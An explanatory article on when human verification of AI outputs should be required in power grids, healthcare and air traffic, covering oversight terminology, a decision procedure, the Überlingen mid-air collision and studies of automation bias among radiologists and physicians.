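# Human verification of AI decisions in power grids, healthcare and transport

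## What human verification means and where it sits in a decision

Human verification means that a qualified person examines an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output and accepts, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. It matters most in sectors where a wrong output can injure people or cut off a service they rely on, such as electricity supply, healthcare and transport. Governments call the systems behind such services critical infrastructure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) includes power networks, railways and air traffic management in this group because safety, health and economic stability depend on them.

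Anyone who runs, buys or regulates AI in these sectors has to decide when a check by a person should be compulsory, and what it takes for that person to actually stop a wrong output. Both decisions depend on what counts as a check, and people use the same few terms for quite different arrangements.

### Verification, supervision, override and audit

Human verification and human supervision differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Under verification, an output has no effect until the person approves it. Under supervision, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so an output takes effect unless the person stops it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base a classification on this difference. They compare a required approval to a gate, because no decision comes out until the person opens it, and a right of veto to a switch, because the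 person can redirect a process that otherwise runs to its end.

Waiting for a person to verify an AI output is not always safer than acting on it. A patient may need a scan result that week, or a delayed switching action may come too late to save a power line.

A person can have the power to override an AI system under either arrangement. A radiologist overrides an AI tool by rejecting its finding, and a rail supervisor overrides an automatic timetable change by halting it. But having this power doesn't mean that anyone looks at the system's outputs. Baum and Laux describe a manager who can, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. A company could truthfully report that its managers have this power even if none of them had ever looked at a recommendation.

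An audit happens after the output has taken effect. It can change how the system behaves later, but it comes too late to stop the decision under review. Baum and Laux point out that the distinction depends on whether the person can still intervene before the output takes effect, not on elapsed time. Suppose a reviewer reads a batch of decisions overnight. If the batch cannot go out without the reviewer's signature, the review is verification, however long it takes. If it goes out at eight in the morning unless the reviewer vetoes it, the reviewer is supervising. If it went out the evening before, the review is an audit.

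Large organisations usually run several of these at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in head scans. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the AI's flags and decides on treatment. A senior radiologist audits those decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. The law groups such roles under the wider term "human oversight", but only the doctor who reviews the flag can stop a wrong result from reaching the patient that day.

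Verification requires both a gate and an examination of the decision. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a compulsory signature is a gate however routine it has become, because the decision cannot proceed without it. A person who clicks "accept" without looking is therefore causally necessary but does not verify the decision.

### Three decisions, from sensor to physical effect

A grid operator is the engineer in a control room who keeps a high-voltage network within its limits. Sensors in substations measure currents and voltages and report which circuit breakers are open. These sensors are part of the network's operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Software in the control room uses the readings to calculate how heavily each line is loaded. When a line approaches its thermal limit, the most current it can carry without overheating,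 an AI tool might recommend opening one breaker and closing another so that part of the power takes a different route. If the operator examines the recommendation and approves it, the OT carries the command to the breakers and they move. No other person reviews the command before it takes effect, so the only remaining safeguards are automatic protections, such as the relays that disconnect an overloaded line.

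Most grid operators still search for remedies themselves. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), writing from inside RTE, the company that runs the French transmission grid, described engineers who look for a remedy mostly by hand and from experience, then test it in a simulation before they act. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe much the same practice and a proposed assistant that would recommend the remedy. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call GridOptions the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It presents evidence for and against a range of options, so the operator has more to do than accept or reject a single answer.

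Human verification has a time limit. Mussi and colleagues define the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time the action needs to work. If a line will reach its limit at 14:20 and the switching takes five minutes, the operator must decide by 14:15. A power station that needs two hours to start is an option only if the operator decides by 12:20. The time the software spends calculating reduces the time left for the human check.

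The second decision is made in breast cancer screening. A radiographer positions the patient, an X-ray machine records the mammogram, and an AI tool marks areas that look suspicious. In the arrangement Baum and Laux describe, a radiologist then reviews the image, considers the patient's history and decides whether to recommend further tests. If she does, other staff take new images and a pathologist may examine a tissue sample before anyone operates, so more people can catch a mistake.

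If the tool marks nothing, a radiologist who reads every image can still find a cancer that the tool missed. But if a clinic sent only marked images to a radiologist, a patient with an unmarked image would go straight to getting a letter saying that all is well, and nobody would have verified the tool's output. Leaving an image unmarked is also an output, and when the tool has missed a cancer, the physical effect is that the patient goes untreated.

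In the third case, an air traffic controller is responsible for the aircraft in one block of airspace. Radar and aircraft transponders report positions, and software projects the flight paths forward and finds two aircraft that will pass too close to each other. An AI tool proposes that one of them turn 20 degrees to the right. The controller accepts the proposal or picks another solution, and gives the instruction by radio or data link. The pilot reads it back and turns. In this case a second person, the pilot, stands between the approval and the physical effect, and can refuse the turn after seeing a thunderstorm on the new course. But the pilot checks whether the aircraft can safely fly the turn, and only the controller has the full traffic picture needed to judge whether the turn resolves the conflict without creating another.

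### Four stages, each automated to its own degree

A standard model in human-factors research, set out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides a task into four stages: gathering data (information acquisition), turning the data into an assessment or forecast (information analysis), choosing an action (decision selection) and carrying it out (action implementation). Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, and the model is meant to help them decide which functions to automate and how far.

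| Stage | Switching action on the grid | Suspicious mammogram | Course change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Sensors report currents, voltages and breaker positions | Radiographer positions the patient; machine records the image | Radar and transponders report positions |
| Information analysis | Software forecasts the overload | AI marks suspicious areas; radiologist reads the image too | Software projects flight paths and finds the conflict |
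| Decision selection | AI recommends; operator accepts, changes or rejects | Radiologist decides whether to order more tests | AI proposes; controller accepts, changes or rejects |
| Action implementation | Control system moves the breakers | Clinic staff carry out the tests | Controller instructs; pilot turns the aircraft |

Of the three tools, the one for mammography works at the analysis stage and leaves the decision to the radiologist. The other two extend to the decision stage. On the grid, the action is also automatic, so the operator's approval is the only manual step.

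The decision stage also has a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux object that the move from level 5 to level 6 is a change of kind rather than one more step on the scale, because the computer no longer needs approval to act. They are right about the consequence, since an operator who is busy with another alarm blocks the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

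The four stages can safely be used to record who does what, but predicting how well people will do their part requires separate evidence. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with much of his criticism that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often differ from what observers find there.

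### Why "is there a human in the loop?" is too coarse a question

The answer is yes for all three examples, but it leaves out nearly everything a hospital, grid company or regulator would need to know. This is partly because the phrase "human in the loop" has meant different things. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three separate fields. In aviation, the human was a user who must prevent harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, someone who authorises a grave action; and in machine learning, a source of feedback for training. *Humanwashing* (2026) rejects the loop metaphor for decision systems altogether. A robot's controller sends a command, senses the result and corrects itself, which is a real loop. A decision system draws on many sources, and nobody routinely sends the outcome back to each of them. For example, a mammography tool may never be updated with the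 fact that a woman it passed as healthy developed cancer a year later.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual distinction between three human roles: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and handles exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. These roughly correspond to verification, supervision and later review. The distinction improves on using "human in the loop" for all three, but it still assigns one human role to the whole system. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Because the driver's role differs between these decisions, human verification has to be assessed for each decision separately.

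A description of human verification also has to specify the software's operating mode. Mussi and colleagues discuss a proposed system that predicts how air traffic supervisors should split or merge blocks of airspace. It could either recommend its plans or carry them out itself, and both versions could use the same prediction code. Similarly, a grid company could add a timer to its switching tool that automatically carries out a recommendation after 60 seconds, and still describe the tool as having a human in the loop.

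Verification also depends on what the person knows. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgement alongside the machine from people who form it through the machine. The radiologist can look at the image before she sees any marks, and she has the patient's history, which the tool may lack. That history is independent information, meaning evidence that comes neither from the AI nor from the AI's own inputs. The grid operator tests the recommendation in a simulation, but this is a weak check if the simulation starts from the same readings as the AI. If a faulty sensor reports an open breaker as closed, both calculations begin with the wrong grid and will agree with each other. Phoning a crew at the substation would be a better check than running the simulation again.

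### Terms for counting errors

A false positive is an alarm when there is no problem, such as a mark on a scan of a healthy breast or a warning about two aircraft that would have passed well apart. A false negative is a real problem that the system does not report. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. The base rate is the share of real cases among everything the system examines.

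The base rate, or how common a condition is among the people tested, affects the share of a tool's flags that are correct more than most people expect. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that 10,000 women attend screening, 60 of them have cancer, and the tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It would flag 54 of the 60 women with cancer and 994 of the 9,940 without it, so about one in 19 of its flags would be correct. In a clinic for women with symptoms, where 600 in 10,000 have cancer, the same tool would produce 540 true flags and 940 false ones, so more than one in three would be correct.

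Such figures hold only within a system's operating domain, the conditions for which its makers designed and tested it. A mammography tool tested on one manufacturer's X-ray machines may do worse on another's. Conditions on the grid also change. Marot and colleagues noted that the spread of renewable power was changing the network's behaviour even within a single year, so familiar remedies might stop working.

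The same measures apply to the person checking the AI, with the AI's mistakes as the thing to find. The checker's sensitivity is then the detection rate, the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the person catches and corrects. The false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the person wrongly changes or rejects. The base rate is the share of outputs that are wrong, and it can differ sharply between kinds of output from the same tool. In the screening example, the AI is wrong about nearly every image it flags. It is wrong about only six of the 8,952 images it doesn't flag, or about one in 1,500, and the radiologist has to find those six despite automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions.

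## Deciding whether a person must approve an action

Requiring a person's approval can prevent harm only if that person has time to check the output and can tell if it is wrong. Grid companies and hospitals have for decades let machines act alone when there is no time for a check. Protective relays disconnect faulty power lines, and implanted defibrillators shock hearts that have stopped pumping blood.

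Six questions can help an organisation decide which of its AI outputs need approval. It should ask them about one kind of output at a time, and in this order, because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

### The decision procedure

1. How bad is the worst plausible error? The answer should cover what the system might do with a faulty sensor or an unusual input, not just what it did in testing. It should also cover the harm from failing to act. If the worst result is a modest extra cost, automatic action with later review is usually enough. If people could die or a city could lose power, the other questions matter.

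2. Can someone undo the error before it does serious harm? A planner can correct a bad schedule in the morning, but nobody can take back a drug that is already in a patient's blood. A reversible error speaks for automatic action under human supervision, and an irreversible one for approval in advance. Somebody also has to notice the error in time, which is less likely when harm builds up from many small mistakes.

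3. Does the time budget allow a check? The time before the last moment to decide has to cover a proper look at the evidence as well as the click on "accept". Volume counts too. An operator who needs three minutes for each recommendation can check at most 20 an hour, and only by doing nothing else. If the check doesn't fit, an approval requirement will either delay the action or produce signatures without checks.

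4. Does the checker have independent information, and the skill to use it? CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, wrote guidance on AI in operational technology with agencies from five other countries. They suggest training staff to test AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature and voltage readings or their own senses. A checker who can do this is a reason to require approval. One who sees only the AI's conclusion adds little safety.

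5. How well does anyone know the AI's error rate inside its operating domain? A low rate, measured under the conditions of actual use, speaks for automatic action. An unknown rate speaks for approval, which also produces evidence, since every careful check adds a case to the record. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would keep GridOptions, the grid control-room tool, under full human control until it has shown that it is reliable.

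6. Would a separate technical limit stop a harmful action anyway? An interlock, for example, prevents one switch from moving while another is in the wrong position. If such a limit covers the worst error and doesn't depend on the AI, the system can act alone inside it. If it covers only some errors, a person still has to look for the rest. Someone must also confirm that the limit is switched on. From radar recordings, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found aircraft flying every day in core European airspace with their collision-avoidance system out of service or set to give warnings without instructions.

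### When neither approval nor automation is safe

A tool should not act alone if its worst error would be fatal and irreversible, nobody knows how often it is wrong, and no technical limit would prevent that error. But a person's approval won't make the tool safe if there is no time for a check or the checker has no independent information. In that case, the organisation can add a hard technical limit, slow the process down, or not deploy the tool.

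A hard limit works if engineers can define the harmful outputs in advance, such as any pressure above a fixed value. CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend thresholds at which a plant returns to a non-AI system. But it's hard to set a limit for harm that depends on circumstances. For example, a drug dose within the normal range can still be wrong for a particular patient.

When a checker has too little time, slowing the process down solves the problem. A grid company, for example, can look for overloads in the next day's forecast, as GridOptions does within a 24-hour horizon, instead of waiting until a line is close to its limit. If the checker lacks independent information, the extra time helps only if someone uses it to get some, perhaps by repeating a blood test.

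If neither remedy works, the organisation should keep its existing method. That method also makes errors, so refusing a new tool can also lead to deaths. Keeping the existing method is still the better choice when nobody can show that the tool would do less harm. The organisation can continue to test the tool, without letting it act, on past cases or alongside the existing method.

### Six decisions compared

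The table applies the procedure to six decisions. Only some of these systems use AI today, but the same questions would apply if AI took over the decision.

| Decision | Worst plausible error | Time for a check | Separate limit | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay trips a line | A fault stays connected, or a healthy line goes out of service | A fraction of a second | Backup relays | Automatic |
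| Automatic generation control adjusts power stations | A run of wrong signals pushes the grid out of balance | A few seconds per signal | Limits on each station's output | Automatic, under supervision |
| Software forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand | Too few power stations are ready | Hours | Reserve capacity, later forecasts | Automatic, with review of unusual days |
| Control room issues a switching order | A blackout, or a worker's death | Usually minutes or longer | Interlocks, for some errors | Human approval |
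| Implanted defibrillator gives a shock | No shock during a cardiac arrest | Seconds | Cap on repeated shocks | Automatic |
| Hospital sets a chemotherapy dose | A fatal overdose | Usually hours | Maximum dose, for gross errors | Human approval |

Relays and defibrillators are the clearest precedents for automatic action, because waiting for a person would make them useless. A relay measures current and voltage and opens a breaker before an engineer could read the display. A patient whose heart has stopped pumping loses consciousness within seconds and can't approve a shock. Still, a relay can mistakenly disconnect a healthy line and push its load onto the neighbouring ones, and a defibrillator can give a painful shock that the patient didn't need.

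People still make important decisions about both devices before the devices act. A protection engineer chooses the relay's settings, and a cardiologist programs the heart rates at which the defibrillator will act. They approve a rule instead of each action, and they can study the device's recordings afterwards.

Conventional relays are a limited precedent for letting AI act without human approval. An engineer can calculate what a conventional relay will do in a given fault, then test it by feeding in artificial currents. Nobody can check a neural network with thousands of inputs as completely. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. An AI relay would have to act as quickly as a conventional one, which leaves no time for human approval, but the conventional relay's safety record would not show that the AI relay is safe.

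Automatic generation control is software that keeps electricity supply and demand in balance by sending power stations a signal every few seconds to adjust their output. If it sent one every four seconds, an operator would have to approve 21,600 signals a day. A single wrong signal does little damage because the next one can correct it. But a faulty frequency meter could make every signal wrong in the same direction, so the software needs limits on how far it can change each station's output, and an operator who can suspend it.

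Having plenty of time to check a day-ahead demand forecast is not enough reason to require a person's approval. Grid operators hold reserves and update the forecast during the day, so most errors cost money rather than cutting off anyone's power. Operators also learn the error rate quickly because they can compare the forecast with actual demand every day. Human review is most useful when reserves are low or when past demand is a poor guide, such as before a severe storm or an unusual public event.

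An operator can usually reclose a breaker that was opened by mistake, but can't undo the death of a worker on a line that someone has switched back on. An interlock that checks switch positions doesn't detect a crew on the line, but an operator can find out whether one is there by phoning the crew.

A person should also approve chemotherapy doses. A pharmacist usually has hours to compare the dose with the patient's weight, blood tests and earlier treatment. Software that enforces a maximum dose would stop a tenfold overdose, but it could allow a dose that is safe for most people and dangerous for someone with failing kidneys.

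### The Überlingen collision

Human and automatic decisions can also conflict, and in 2002 such a conflict killed 71 people. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard device that detects other aircraft nearby. It first issues a warning called a traffic advisory. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which instructs the crew to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

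TCAS follows fixed rules. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), TCAS projects both flight paths forward at constant velocity and tests a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond. In simulations, it reduced the risk of mid-air collision by a factor of about eight when only one of the aircraft had the system.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives a second-by-second account of what followed.

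The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict alert from his screen and cut his main phone lines, and the backup phone system had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone him, but couldn't get through.

Both crews received a traffic advisory 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. Its crew had just begun to do so when TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system called for a climb. The captain answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller, who then repeated his instruction. The Boeing's captain followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided at 34,890 feet, and nobody survived.

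The two crews acted on different instructions, and either instruction would probably have worked if both crews had acted on it. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS would have separated the aircraft if the Tupolev had climbed.

The controller couldn't correct this because he didn't know about the TCAS instructions; he depended on the pilots to report them by radio. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, when the copilot was back in his seat and the frequency was free, but the message overlapped with a call from a third aircraft and the controller missed it.

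The two crews also worked under different rules. Before the collision, Russian procedure put the controller's instruction first, while European procedure put TCAS first, according to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal. The Tupolev's operating manual described following the controller as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional one. The BFU listed such contradictions among the collision's causes.

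### The priority rule and its limits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, had already advised pilots to follow TCAS in such a conflict, in training objectives from 1997. ICAO (2002) reminded governments of this in a letter two months after the Überlingen collision. ACAS is the general name for systems such as TCAS. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes an earlier case over Japan in January 2001, in which a controller's instruction conflicted with the automatic one and passengers and crew were injured in the near-collision that followed.

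ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Aircraft Operations* (2003) made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They must tell the controller as soon as they can, and the controller may not then try to change the flight path until the pilots report that they are returning to the original instruction. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets out the same duty for pilots in UK law.

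The rule favours the system with the better information for this decision. The controller may not know that TCAS has issued an instruction, and FlightGlobal reported that the controller's radar is also less accurate and updates more slowly. Pilots may still refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take priority over TCAS.

ICAO also kept a clause that lets pilots use their best judgement. In its 2004 report, the BFU criticised similar wording in the older procedures because it gave pilots a choice that the design of TCAS doesn't allow for. The criticism seems fair. EASA (2013), the EU's aviation safety agency, warned that some crews still took their manuals as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they could see.

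Under the priority rule, pilots must carry out the TCAS decision without verifying it, but many don't do so correctly. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data from nine million flight hours and classed only 38% of advisories as followed. Pilots ignored or flew against 58%. Compliance was higher when measured 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still flying almost a third incorrectly.

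Pilots report better compliance than the radar study found. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a survey of 3,800 pilots by IATA and EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation behind the radar study, put the share of advisories not followed at 15%. Part of the gap may come from pilots who reacted but climbed or descended too slowly to meet the radar study's criteria. FlightGlobal reported that EUROCONTROL conceded it could not directly determine whether poor compliance had reduced safety. Still, crews clearly need to practise following a priority rule as well as read it. The Tupolev's crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator, because their simulators didn't have it.

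### The case for automatic action

Electrical faults and cardiac arrests can cause harm too fast for a person to prevent it. The case for letting AI act without approval depends on how soon action is needed, not on how fast the AI is. If a tool calculates a chemotherapy dose in one second but treatment starts tomorrow, skipping the pharmacist's check has no benefit. Automation also makes mistakes happen faster, and CISA and ASD's ACSC advise caution with AI that directly controls equipment because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

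Automatic systems can also be more consistent than people, which matters most when several machines have to coordinate. TCAS can separate two aircraft only if both crews follow their units' instructions. But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes. If dosing software mishandles a rare kidney condition, every hospital using that version will have the same problem, while ten pharmacists are less likely to all make the same error.

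Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can give different answers to the same question because engineers usually build randomness into them. They can also invent plausible information. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

The remaining argument for removing the person is that people make errors. The Zurich controller, for example, overlooked two aircraft on crossing paths at the same height. But the BFU found that he was working with two radar screens set to different scales and without the visual alert, which would have drawn his attention in time. The accident is therefore a reason to give people better warnings as well as to automate more actions. The people who program and maintain automatic systems can also make errors, and in Zurich maintenance work had disabled the alert.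 Before removing the person, an organisation has to show that the automatic system makes fewer or less harmful errors on the same task in the same conditions.

### The case for human approval

Designers can't foresee every situation, and a person may be able to reason through one that no rule covers. The Überlingen mid-air collision was a case that the designers of TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, had missed. TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew flew the wrong way, but only under set conditions, including a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending together and didn't meet those conditions.

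The accident is weaker evidence that a person would have filled the gap. The BFU doubted that the controller could have found a safe instruction in the remaining seconds, even if he had noticed that both aircraft were descending. People need time and practice to handle surprises, and relying on AI can erode their skills. The argument for requiring a person's approval is therefore stronger for a switching plan before an unusual storm than for a last-second manoeuvre.

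The claim that a person has context the system lacks is easier to test. Someone should be able to name the missing fact and explain how the checker would learn it. The pharmacist might know the result of this morning's blood test, and the grid operator might know where a repair crew is working.

A person's extra information is a reason to require their approval only if it is good enough to correct the machine. Pilots can look out of the window, and in the survey by EUROCONTROL and IATA, seeing the other aircraft was the main reason for not following a TCAS advisory, at 45%. But ICAO warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the advisory, especially at night. The BFU accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but found that the pilot has no better basis for that decision than TCAS can provide.

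Human approval also identifies someone who can answer for a decision. Holding that person responsible for an error is fair only if they had a real chance to discover it. If they can't check the output, requiring their signature assigns blame without reducing the risk.

Accountability also doesn't require a person to approve every action. People are responsible too when they choose a relay's settings, approve a safety limit or decide to install a system. The BFU listed as one cause that managers in Zurich had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while the other rested.

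## How well people catch AI errors

In mammography experiments, radiologists who saw a wrong AI suggestion reached the right answer in only a fifth to a half of cases. AI errors were far more common in these experiments than they would be in a hospital, and people checking AI in some other trials did better. But even skilled people often miss problems they would have caught without the AI.

### Bainbridge and the cockpit experiments

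The difficulty is older than AI. The psychologist Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator watched it. A company installs such a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then gives the operator what Bainbridge called the "impossible task" of making sure it does the job properly. The computer takes more factors into account than a person can, and does so faster, so the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to run the process, it is a poor test of the computer's decisions.

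By the late 1990s, psychologists were using flight simulators to study how people rely on automated advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to fly a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. On some events, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the students with the aid responded far less often than those who had only the flight instruments. On the other events, the aid modestly improved performance. *Automation* compared performance on the same events with and without an aid, and concluded that people missed events because they had the aid, not because they were complacent in general.

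In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. A compulsory signature may therefore not be enough to make people check carefully. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there, so a checker's own account of having checked is weak evidence.

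### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

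| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the study's publisher. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they did more than twice as well as the beginners but still got most of the images wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reported that the beginners rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two.

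The radiologists never rated the images without suggestions, so they might have given some of the wrong ratings anyway. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, avoided this problem by having ten readers read the same 60 cases twice, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The readers came from the British breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. On the 14 cancers that the tool had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

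By contrast, the readers did better with the tool on 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, where their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman's images on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious spot without AI, and only two did so with it, although the tool had marked three. The tool gave its marks low scores, 10% and 35%, which may have reassured the readers. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the order could have affected both results, but seeing the images a second time is unlikely to explain why readers missed more cancers.

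### Doctors checking language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. The physicians diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reported that about 70% of participants in both groups used the advice.

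In one trial, physicians given correct AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group and no group without AI, so it can't show whether the training helped or whether flawed advice was worse than none.

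*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial with 72 trained physicians, which used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again placed deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw a warning light based on ratings from three other language models, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Both trials come from preprints that have not yet been peer reviewed. Because the researchers wrote the errors, the results reflect the physicians' performance more than the model's. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but doctors might be no better at noticing those that remained.

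### Whether the pair beats the better partner

A checker who misses errors can still improve overall results if the AI alone or the person alone would do worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to human verification. The paper measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation, or typical spread. A positive number means the human-AI pair did better.

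| Comparison | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against whichever partner was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
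| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain for creative work could be due to chance, because its interval includes zero. The last two rows matter most for verification. One team tested several tasks using the same interface and equally accurate AI. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When it was identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

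If that is right, human checks should help less on average, and may do harm, as AI systems become more accurate than the people checking them. But the severity of errors matters too. A grid operator who wrongly rejects several good switching plans may still be worth having if she stops the one that would cause a blackout.

The same team has since studied generative AI, which includes language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some of the figures may be wrong. The overall pattern is more credible because it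 matches the earlier review, which used conventional methods.

*AI Consilium* (2026) reports broadly similar results from three randomised trials with doctors. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In 2025, Goh's team found that doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

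### Why people miss AI errors

Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing something that the system didn't flag. Wrong advice at least gives the checker a claim to examine. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers rated brain scans on which an AI tool had marked harmless features as aneurysms (weak spots in an artery). Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the tool and only 23% with it, while very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times.

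Experience may protect less well against errors of omission, because nothing prompts the expert to look. The experienced readers in the British study still missed many more cancers when the tool did not flag them. Eye-tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on those cases slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane attributes the missed cancers to this difference. A 6% drop seems too small to explain all of them. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not flagged it. The Dratsch results show that experience does not reliably protect against wrong advice either.

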